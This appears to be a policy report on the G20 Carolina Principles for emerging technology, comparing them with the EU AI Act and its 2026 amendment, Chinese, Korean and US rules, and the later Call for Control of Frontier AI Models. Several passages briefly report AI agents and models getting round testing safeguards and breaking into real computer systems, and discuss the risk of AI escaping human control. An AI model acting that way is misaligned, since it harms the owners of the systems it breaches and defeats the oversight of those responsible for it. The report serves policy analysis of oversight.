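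He also predicted that a child growing up today would never be smarter than AI and would never know a world without intelligent products. Whether the first prediction is true depends on what "smarter" means. On the same day, Altman told Axios (2026) that models were becoming superhuman in "many of their capabilities", which implies that they are not in others. The prediction is reasonable for tasks that a test can measure, because AI keeps improving and children's brains do not. But it covers a lifetime of about 80 years, and nobody has evidence about AI that far ahead.

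### From 100,000 tokens to 100 billion

Altman's most striking numbers were about how much AI people use. He apologised for giving them from memory, and said the token was a silly unit but could stand for an amount of intelligence.

| | Early 2020 | Mid-2026 | Six and a half years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest user Altman knew of, tokens a month | 100,000 | Hundreds of billions | No forecast |
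| Average person, tokens a month | 0 | 100,000 | About 100 billion |

The average person now uses as much AI as the heaviest user did in 2020. Altman assumed that the same thing would happen again, which would raise average use a millionfold in 78 months. That is about 20 doublings, or one roughly every four months.

This extrapolates a long way from very little evidence. The average started at zero, so it has no past growth rate to extend, and it has caught up with the heaviest user only once. The heaviest user in 2020 was an OpenAI employee trying a product that hardly anyone else had, which made that record easy to match.

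A hundred billion tokens is about 75 billion English words. A person reading day and night for a month could read only about 11 million, so AI agents working in the background would have to use nearly all the tokens. That is possible, and the heaviest users presumably work this way already.

Energy is a harder limit. Even if the world used 50 times as much power for AI as it does today, each token would have to use 20,000 times less energy. Engineers would need to improve efficiency more than fourfold every year. Altman expects "great gains in efficiency" but thinks the world will need much more infrastructure anyway, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. In February he conceded that concern about AI's total energy use was fair, The Indian Express' *'Humans use lot of energy too'* reported.

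More tokens do not necessarily bring more benefit, either. A model can use ten times as many tokens to reach the same answer, and the customer pays for all of them. *Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming 'a huge issue'* (Morales, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI was looking for ways to give customers better value. A forecast of token use is therefore closer to a forecast of OpenAI's sales volume than to an estimate of public benefit.

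### Altman's warnings

Asked what could hold AI back over the next five years, Altman said that some things would go very wrong in cybersecurity unless people acted with considerable urgency. He also named biosecurity (protection against dangerous germs and toxins) and expected bigger challenges later. If people did not manage these risks, he said, society would adopt AI less and more slowly than it deserved.

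He also worried about the concentration of power. If some countries invest early and others do not, or if computing power stays scarce, he said, AI could become something "the rich" compete for at enormous expense. He proposed building more computing capacity, which OpenAI also needs.

Altman's warning about cybersecurity was the best supported of his claims to the ministers, because his own company's agents had already carried out a serious attack. He was more worried in his interview with Axios than on stage. He said that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" and expected progress on safety to set the pace of new releases from then on. But he also thought things had gone "quite well so far".

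Warnings about AI can also benefit the companies that make them. Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic have faced criticism that the rules they support would burden smaller competitors more than themselves. But Altman has asked for rules in front of governments that could impose them. In June, less than three months before Chapel Hill, he told the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", according to MEXC's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities'* (2026).

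### What the forecasts mean for lighter rules

Musk combined his forecasts with a request that new things be legal by default. The forecasts give that request limited support, because hardly any rule would delay all of AI's benefits. If AI will add $20 trillion a year, delaying all of it for a month would cost about $1.7 trillion. But a 30-day review of a new model delays only what that model can do better than those already on sale.

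Larger benefits also tend to come with larger risks. A program that can do anything digital can carry out any digital crime, and one that speeds up the search for medicines may help someone looking for a poison. The forecasts therefore make the decision more important but don't settle whether to delay. Musk's forecast raises the yearly benefit (*b*) in the formula for when delay is worthwhile, but if the same abilities raise the possible loss (*L*) in proportion, the answer does not change.

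Musk and Altman both thought that a lack of infrastructure would hold AI back, which supports faster action on electricity. Governments can address this through permits for power stations, grid connections and data centres. Those permits are separate from the rules on how developers test their models, so a government could speed up permits while tightening the testing rules.

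## Whether the principles conflict with binding AI laws

The Carolina Principles cannot override a statute, but opponents of an AI law can quote them against it. That would be awkward for a government that endorsed the principles but enforces a law that fails their tests. The EU and South Korea have AI laws that apply across sectors, while China regulates particular kinds of AI service. The United States has no general federal AI law but has intervened when it thought a model was dangerous.

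### How the EU's AI Act works

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and has taken effect in stages. Most of its rules depend on what an AI system is used for. The European Commission, the EU's executive, divides systems into four levels of risk, and the rules for high-risk systems have two starting dates.

| Level | Examples | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | Banned | February 2025 |
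| High, by use | Software that sorts CVs or scores borrowers | Risk assessment, good data, activity logs and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| High, in products | AI safety parts of surgical robots | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 |
| Minimal | Spam filters, video games | None | – |

The vast majority of AI systems in the EU are in the lowest category, according to the Commission.

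Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which other companies build into their own products. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to write technical documentation, tell those companies what the model can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model is capable or widely used enough to pose "systemic risks", its developer must also test it for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. The news site Arab48 pointed out that releasing a model under an open licence does not exempt the developer from these extra duties.

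The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the other rules. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. It has a small staff for this work. Before those powers took effect, it had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news service.

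### Gaps and duplicates in the AI Act

A critic could argue from the EU's own documents that its AI Act conflicts with the principles. Ministers in Chapel Hill wanted to start with sector-specific rules, but *Recital 9*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says the Act's rules should apply "across sectors". EU legislators set duties for hiring, lending and education, which discrimination and consumer protection laws already covered. In 2026 they admitted that applying the Act together with the EU's machinery law "might lead to overlaps", and that compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

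The EU can reply that it looked for gaps before it legislated. The Commission considers existing law "insufficient" for the specific problems of AI, such as when a rejected job applicant cannot find out how a program reached its decision. The AI Act leaves existing rights in place and adds the records people need to use them. It also lets manufacturers include its tests and paperwork in the procedures they already follow for their products, to "avoid duplication", according to *Article 8*, published by the European Commission.

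That is a good defence of record-keeping, but the Act imposes many other duties, and each would need its own justification. The judgement "insufficient" also comes from the Commission, which proposed the law.

The rules on general-purpose models pass the gap test most easily because they deal with the model itself. Whether the rules on hiring and lending pass is debatable. A government that thinks lawsuits deter employer misconduct will consider them duplicative, while one that thinks applicants rarely have the evidence to sue will think they fill a gap. Both readings fit the text because ministers did not define "adequately".

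The EU's case was weakest on products. Suppose a factory press has an AI camera that stops it when a worker's hand comes too close. Machinery law already required the press to be safe, and the AI Act would have added a second set of requirements for the camera. The risk of a crushed hand is old, but the camera may fail in new ways, such as not recognising a hand in a dark glove. A gap-filling rule would cover only these new failures and leave the rest to machinery law.

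### The amendment of July 2026

EU legislators had already decided to do roughly that. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves machinery to "a sectoral approach", in which the Commission must write AI requirements into the machinery law itself. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, including medical devices, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where sector law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, and it can limit the AI Act's duties in those cases. A company that makes an AI diagnostic tool might then have to prove only once that it meets some requirements.

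The same amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for uses such as hiring and lending were due to apply on 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027, while those for AI in products will apply a year later than planned. Legislators delayed the duties because the technical standards and the national authorities that would check compliance were behind schedule, so companies would have had to follow the rules without knowing exactly how.

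The Carolina Principles could not have prompted the EU's amendment, despite their similar content, because the amendment came first. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, and the law came into force on 27 July, five weeks before ministers endorsed the principles. American pressure on the EU's digital rules may have played some part, but that also came before the G20 text. The amendment may even have made it easier for European ministers to accept the principles' clause against duplication, since the EU had already dealt with some duplication in its own rules.

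People lose something when a protective rule is delayed, just as they do when a useful product is delayed, but the G20 clause on opportunity cost omits the first kind of loss. Because of the delay, a job applicant whom a faulty program rejects in early 2027 will not be protected by the logs and human oversight that the original timetable would have required. Some systems will stay exempt even after the new deadline, because a company that lawfully sells one unit before then can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. That gives companies a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, which does not help innovation either.

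The amendment also tightened the law in places. It banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, starting in December 2026, and gave the AI Office more control over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

### The Commission's information requests

The Commission began to use its new powers just before the Chapel Hill meeting. On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, for the regulatory news service MLex, that the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. It sent them after AI models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Some accounts make the requests look like a reply to the Americans because the Commission confirmed them on 1 September, as ministers were meeting in North Carolina,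 but it had sent them days earlier.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August. Henna Virkkunen wrote about them on LinkedIn that weekend, which may explain the difference.

The article describes two separate sets of requests. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, independent testing and the monitoring of models already on sale. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Press reports generally use the figure of 30 for both sets combined, so it is unclear how many companies received questions about safety.

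Under *Article 91*, published by the European Commission, a developer must supply the information the Commission requests, though a request is not an accusation. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, the deadline and the fines for wrong or misleading answers. If the answers are not good enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model. Poor safety measures can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A company with sales of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million.

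Such questions are easy to reconcile with the Carolina Principles, since a regulator can hardly apply the gap test without evidence from the companies.

After the Commission endorsed the principles, a spokesperson still promised in mid-September to enforce the AI Act in full and said it was high time that developers got their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn. It is also building secure facilities to test models itself, so that it doesn't have to rely on what developers report.

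Virkkunen was just as firm. Before the meeting, she had promised "all necessary steps" in a LinkedIn post, which AFP quoted in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026). She repeated the promise in Dublin in October. That month she also argued that the EU had enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control, because its rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and that a panel of 60 scientific experts could advise on new risks.

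Some AI executives warn that their technology could wipe out humanity. According to cash.ch, Virkkunen suspected that such warnings might be partly marketing, but thought that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not sell it. She also saw a clear danger that competition would push companies to release products they had not tested enough. Her argument counters Jensen Huang's view that safety should be left mainly to those companies.

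By 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies and had not announced a penalty. Its conduct since September is good evidence that the G20 text did not restrain it, but it is too early to tell whether its enforcement makes models safer.

### China's rules for AI services

China tends to write new rules for each new kind of AI service. It regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022, then deepfakes and public chatbots in 2023. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. The most important rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023), which require a company whose service could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Providers must also keep the output in line with "core socialist values". The measures do not cover research or tools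 that a company does not offer to the public.

For public chatbots, China's measures are closer to Elon Musk's "default illegal" than anything in the AI Act, which does not require developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model. The measures also fit the gap test poorly in one respect, because Chinese internet law already prohibited much of the content they prohibit. But China did what Washington wanted by giving the main role to an existing body, the Cyberspace Administration of China, instead of setting up a separate AI regulator.

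China can defend its AI rules as a response to a new capability, since no earlier technology could write persuasive text for millions of people at once. It can also cite the sentences on sovereignty and national circumstances. The mention of "fundamental freedoms" is too vague to give other members much basis for objecting to Chinese censorship.

On 3 November China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng (2026), *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The life cycle includes design and training, so these standards would go beyond rules on how particular sectors, such as health care or banking, use AI. The announcement does not contradict the Carolina Principles, but it is not a sign of their influence either. China had put a general AI law on its legislative agenda by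 2023, and the principles give governments no reason to speed up such a law.

Nine days after the endorsement, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai argued in the state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times that Washington wanted lighter rules abroad so that American companies could sell chips, cloud services and models there more cheaply. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, so in the scholar's view it spreads technology to partners and withholds it from competitors. The scholar also warned developing countries that access to a foreign model does not give them their own computing power and engineers.

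This is one academic's opinion, not the government's position. The argument about motives is somewhat persuasive because, as Eastland reported, Howard Lutnick indicated in Chapel Hill that he saw no reason to ease the chip restrictions. But a rule that helps American exporters can also be good policy for the country that adopts it.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is the law most like the EU's but is much less strict. It supports the industry and imposes a limited set of duties. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI or with "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for health care, hiring, loans and nuclear safety. Providers of high-impact systems must also manage risks, keep documents, explain results as far as they can and have people supervise the system.

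Korea imposes separate safety duties on the largest models, starting at 10^26 computing operations in training. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks from 10^25, a tenth of that. A Korean developer could therefore train a model large enough to face the EU's strictest duties but not Korea's equivalent ones.

The AI Basic Act applies across sectors, but it handles duplication much as ministers recommend. A company that has already taken equivalent measures for a high-impact system under another law, such as the one on medical devices, can count them towards its duties under the Act. The science ministry, an existing department, enforces the Act.

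Enforcement has been light so far. The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year, so companies should not face fines until January 2027 at the earliest. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is very small for a large company, so the law will depend more on official orders, reputation and companies' wish to stay on good terms with the ministry.

South Korea shows that a country can have a general AI law and still accept the Carolina Principles. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon presented the Act to the same meeting that endorsed the principles, so he evidently saw no contradiction. Parliament passed the Act in December 2024, and the ministry settled the grace period before the law took effect, so the G20 text cannot explain the Act's leniency. No change to the Act since September has been traced to the principles.

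### Whether the United States follows its own advice

The US Congress has passed no general AI law. Agencies such as the FDA and the FAA apply their own rules, and the White House's tests of frontier models before release are voluntary. States have gone further. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. President Trump has signed an executive order against state laws that obstruct a national AI policy, arguing that a patchwork of state laws is expensive for companies.

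The June 2026 bar on foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 fits less well. Eastland read it as a signal that Washington wanted to keep models capable of powerful cyberattacks from its adversaries, but the bar also applied to close allies in Europe. Infocom, a Greek technology site that cites the Wall Street Journal, describes the measure more broadly as an interruption of the two models on safety grounds. The restriction was temporary, and no lasting American rule stops developers from offering their models to Chinese customers.

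The administration could say that it applied existing rules first, since export control is long-established law. The episode looks worse when judged by the ministers' wish for stable and predictable routes. A German company that had built its customer service on Fable 5 could hardly have foreseen losing it for reasons of American national security. The administration also acted on what the models might do, the "hypothetical" harm that Huang advised ministers not to regulate. It may have been right, but if so, other governments can reasonably act in advance too, and a published law would give companies more warning than a sudden order.

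Members of Congress want to go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Status | What distinguishes it |
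|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Revised bill | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Bill | Approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for unintended actions by models that harm others |

The proposed regulator would sit in the department that hosted the Chapel Hill meeting, three months after a White House official said the United States would press other countries not to set one up. The proposals come from Congress and none is law, so the administration has not contradicted itself. But it can no longer present opposition to new AI regulators as the settled American view.

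All three could pass the gap test because they focus on frontier models. If Congress passed the MONITOR Act, the United States, which proposed the Carolina Principles and criticises the EU for over-regulation, would have a stricter rule than the EU on releasing these models. Developers would have to wait for approval, whereas the EU's AI Act requires them to assess and reduce the risks of their most capable models but not to wait for approval.

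### What influence on national law would look like

In their longer statement, the G20 ministers aim to build national policies "informed by" the Carolina Principles. The clearest sign of this would be a law, or the official explanation accompanying a bill, that cites the principles as a reason for a particular provision. A minister or regulator could also cite them when narrowing a draft. Stan expected governments to use G20 language in this way.

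Borrowed wording would be weaker evidence. Many governments already talk about innovation, trust and sector-specific rules, so using those terms in a new bill would not show that its drafters had read the principles. The phrase "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption" is more distinctive, and a bill that used it would at least suggest that they had.

As the EU amendment shows, a change should also come after September 2026 and differ from what the government was already planning if it is to count as evidence of the principles' influence. American measures are a poor test because the principles began as American policy. A member writing its first AI law would be a better test, especially if an earlier draft included a new regulator or broad duties that the government removed after Chapel Hill.

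No such case has come to light as of early December. Most changes since September have been towards more regulation, with China speeding up its legislation, the Commission enforcing its law and American legislators proposing a regulator. However, three months is a short time in lawmaking, and some influence would be hard to see. If a government decides not to write a bill, there is no text to compare with the principles, and officials who cited them in private may never say so publicly.

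## Calls for international oversight and the leaders' summit

On 21 September 2026, nineteen days after ministers endorsed the Carolina Principles, a group of leaders, some from G20 members, asked for international oversight of the most capable AI models. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), at United Nations headquarters in New York. Like the Carolina Principles, the appeal is non-binding.

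The signatories want AI to remain under "human direction, oversight and control". They cite recent incidents in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and broke into real computer systems. Støre also said that concerns from people in AI companies had prompted the initiative, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

### What the signatories asked for

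The Call contains three requests, each addressed to a different group:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before a model's release and evaluation by independent experts who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
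3. UN member states should build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross "capability thresholds".

It is unclear who would make the testing mandatory. The signatories ask companies to do so, but a company can bind only itself, and it can drop a test from its protocol when a competitor is about to release a better model. Only a law could bind every developer, and the signatories do not explicitly request one.

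The case for sharing incident reports is simpler, because if an AI agent escapes from a test through a flaw in widely used software, other developers need to know within days. Companies have reasons to keep such events quiet, so purely voluntary reporting may miss the most embarrassing ones.

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers a response. For example, states might agree to meet once a model can attack a power grid without human help. The signatories named no thresholds. They also did not set up an agency or a global testing regime (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026), so governments would have to negotiate nearly all the details.

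Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors work under agreements that each country has accepted and check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The comparison gives some idea of what "enable verification" could mean, but AI would be harder to inspect because a developer can copy a model to another computer, while uranium has to be mined and moved. Most of what an inspector would need to see also belongs to private companies.

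UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the initiative and repeated the request for an institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). At the same time, a UN scientific panel released a brief on the loss of human control over AI.

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, thought the plan was too slow. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce European law and existing laws against hacking now, and to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. Spielkamp therefore shares the Carolina Principles' preference for existing rules, but wants to use them to restrain companies.

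### Who backed both texts

The Finnish president's page lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland has two because its president and prime minister both signed. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission. Either another country had joined by then or the count included Finland twice.

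News reports differ on whether France signed. France is not on the Finnish list, but the statement remained open to other leaders, so it could have joined later.

Five G20 members on that list also belonged to the Chapel Hill consensus. The list includes a sixth G20 member, South Africa, which the United States had kept out.

| G20 member | Who signed the Call | Carolina Principles |
|---|---|---|
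| Australia | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese | Part of the consensus |
| Canada | Prime Minister Mark Carney | Part of the consensus |
| Germany | Chancellor Friedrich Merz | Part of the consensus |
| Turkey | Foreign Minister Hakan Fidan | Part of the consensus |
| European Union | Commission President Ursula von der Leyen | Part of the consensus |
| South Africa | President Cyril Ramaphosa | Absent, without an invitation |

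Von der Leyen's signature does not commit every EU country, and France and Italy are both missing from the list. So are the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models. The EU can still require testing of models sold in Europe, but it cannot inspect laboratories in California.

South Africa's signature shows one advantage of working through the UN, where no single country can exclude another from the General Assembly for a year.

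### How the two texts compare

The Carolina Principles cover all emerging technologies, from research grants to everyday use, while the Call covers a small number of AI models. Much of each text therefore deals with subjects the other does not address.

| Subject | Carolina Principles | Call for Control |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding, permits, public purchasing | Many clauses | Nothing |
| Human control of AI | Nothing | A general requirement |
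| Testing | Sandboxes and real-world trials | Mandatory tests before release, independent evaluation |
| Standards | Based on results, including international ones | Common standards that governments coordinate |
| Serious incidents | Nothing | Shared reporting |
| Delay | Consider the benefits people lose | Nothing |
| Help for countries with less expertise | Voluntary capacity building | Access to expertise and trusted evaluation |
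| International governance | National policies and sovereignty, with room for discussions | Explore an institution for standards and verification |

The texts are closest on helping countries that lack expertise. Ministers want to promote capacity building and support "domestic technological capabilities", and the signatories do not want the gap in access to AI's benefits to widen. Training model evaluators in Kenya or Indonesia, for example, would serve both aims.

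The positions on standards are also fairly easy to reconcile. Ministers favour performance-based standards, which require a result and leave the method to the company. A common safety standard could work this way, for instance by requiring a model to refuse to help design a virus however a user phrases the request. The remaining disagreement is about who writes the standard. The Carolina Principles' testing clause refers to "voluntary, market-driven, and industry-led" standards, while the signatories give governments and regional organisations the coordinating role.

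Mandatory testing could count as filling a gap in existing rules, and a government could decide that the testing was worth the delay to each release.

The two texts differ on international governance. Ministers call on members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty", and mention only voluntary cooperation. Verification is of little use if parties can opt out, since a developer or country with something to hide would be among the first to do so.

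### Whether a government can endorse both

A government that backed both texts can argue that exploring an institution is a kind of international discussion, which ministers explicitly allowed. It can also argue that a state exercises its sovereignty when it chooses to join an international body, and can usually leave later.

Canada and the EU can also argue that they have been consistent. Canada said before Chapel Hill that it would raise safety, and Henna Virkkunen made close international coordination a condition there, according to Infocom. On this view, the Call contains what these members could not get into a consensus text with Washington.

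A critic would answer that the two texts are compatible only because both are vague. The Carolina Principles make national policy the rule and "engagement in international discussions" the exception, and a body that sets standards and enables verification would go beyond discussion. If leaders adopt the principles in Miami, American diplomats can cite the sentence on sovereignty to oppose the institution that Carney, Merz and the others requested. A government whose statements support both positions has not made clear which it prefers. The conflict would be sharper if ministers had promised to create no new regulators, as some news reports wrongly suggested.

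The defence is stronger on the wording, because the signatories asked states to "explore" an institution, which doesn't require giving up sovereignty. But the defence weakens as the institution gains power. Few governments would object to a body that published tests for anyone to use. A body that sent inspectors into data centres would need each country's consent, and one that could halt a release in another country would be very hard to reconcile with the Carolina Principles. The members that endorsed both texts have not said how much power they would give such an institution.

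### Trump's remarks in Shenzhen

President Trump has left less room for international oversight than the text his administration proposed. In September he posted that the only control AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). On 19 November he spoke in Shenzhen, China, to leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), several of whom also lead G20 members. He called AI "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management.

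Reports differ on one important word in Trump's next sentence. Hindustan Times' *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled* quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026), Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* have "globalist regulation".

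If he said "globalist", he was rejecting international control, not national laws, which is consistent with the Carolina Principles' sentence on sovereignty. "Robust" would extend his objection to strong national laws. That would go well beyond the principles, which allow new rules where old ones fall short. In all four reports, he also opposed anything to "control" or "stifle" the technology, so even the "globalist" version is discouraging for supporters of the Call.

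Carney had told the same gathering a day earlier that the lack of global governance of AI was an "enormous risk" and that it was "past time" to develop international frameworks, Daily Sabah reported. Canada and the United States had supported the Carolina Principles eleven weeks before.

The United States does cooperate on AI with countries it chooses. On 15 November it signed a declaration with nine partners, including India, on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains. In September, Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to set up a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents, and they were due to work out the details in Shenzhen. The channel could provide part of what the Call's signatories want from shared reporting, and it would connect the two most important countries, but other governments would not necessarily learn anything from it.

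### From Paris to the Manchester Compact

France then organised its own appeal. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together online to support independent assessments and better incident reporting. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Developers promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models, and a public directory would contain non-sensitive test results. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical exchanges but said that states could monitor models in different ways, which is close to the ministers' position in Chapel Hill.

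Britain, which is also missing from the Finnish list, wants to bring the subject back into the G20 when it takes over the presidency for 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 22 September that AI would be central to that presidency. According to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026), he presented Britain as an "honest broker" and announced an AI alliance with the United States to protect critical infrastructure. His model was the G20's work in the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed on principles that each country then implemented.

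On 30 November Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact. It would rest on four "guardrails" set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. Finally, AI should benefit the public, especially in science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

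The second and third guardrails closely resemble requests in the Call, but the published plan does not include a new international institution. Each country would implement the agreed principles itself, so a government could support the Manchester Compact without departing from the Carolina Principles on sovereignty. The drawback is that the G20 would again depend on each member's willingness to follow through.

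Burnham hopes to secure agreement at the summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027 (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). He conceded that the world could not wait that long to act (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had told him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though this remained "highly uncertain". It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

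The British institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the Miami summit, so leaders may be able to discuss them there. Britain is well placed to write these standards. The Associated Press put the budget of the institute's American equivalent at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's.

Even as host, Britain will need consensus to adopt the compact. The United States could block it, and so could China, which may not want foreign experts examining its companies' models. Burnham could avoid a veto by making the text vaguer, with phrases such as "where appropriate" in the clause on independent checks. If the text became too vague, however, it would differ little from the Carolina Principles.

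### What leaders may adopt in Miami

G20 leaders will meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, again without South Africa, and consider whether to formally adopt the Carolina Principles.

No draft of the leaders' declaration is public as of 6 December. Most of what is known about it comes from Russian officials, who have their own interest in how the talks are seen. In early October, Russia's sherpa, Denis Agafonov, said that the Americans were preparing a concise but substantive text, according to Sputnik's *G20 Could Become Platform for Discussing AI Regulation* (2026). A month later, deputy foreign minister Alexander Pankin said that the text centred on economic problems and that parts of it needed considerable work, Komsomolskaya Pravda reported.

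The main dispute is about trade. According to the Russian agency Novy Den, the United States wants to revise world trade rules in a way that would legitimise its tariffs, and other members object. They disagree over the principle that a country should offer all members of the World Trade Organization the same terms. Negotiators have one more round of talks before the summit. No member is known to have objected to the Carolina Principles.

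Other ministers have found it harder to agree. Foreign ministers ended their meeting in Atlanta on 31 October with only a chair's statement, as finance ministers had in Asheville. *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*, in The Rio Times, reports Secretary of State Marco Rubio's explanation that some participants in current wars were at the table. The Carolina Principles are therefore one of the few texts this year that the host can present to leaders as already agreed.

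If leaders agree on a declaration, they could endorse the principles in a sentence or attach the full text. Endorsement would mean the heads of government themselves had backed the text. They could instead choose weaker wording, such as "take note of", which ministers used for the 2019 recommendations on AI.

If the tariff dispute blocks the declaration, Trump could praise the principles in a chair's statement, but that would not count as adoption by the other leaders. The leaders could still adopt the principles in a short separate text on technology. The ministers' September endorsement would stand in any case.

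Leaders will also have to decide whether to repeat their earlier commitments on AI. At the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, which the United States boycotted, they promised to work for international cooperation that would share AI's benefits and reduce its risks. According to RIA Novosti, they listed human rights, safety and human oversight among the issues to address. The Carolina Principles mention none of the three. A member that signed the Call could ask leaders to repeat the Johannesburg wording in Miami. No member has publicly done so, and the United States would probably resist a text adopted in its absence.

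Russia might also reopen the question of which countries should take part. Agafonov called South Africa's exclusion "absolutely unlawful" and said that the BRICS countries, a group of emerging economies that includes China, India and Brazil, agreed. But the same countries joined the Chapel Hill consensus without South Africa, and they may well join another without it. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov will lead the Russian delegation, and Trump said on 4 December that he did not expect President Vladimir Putin to come, according to Vedomosti.
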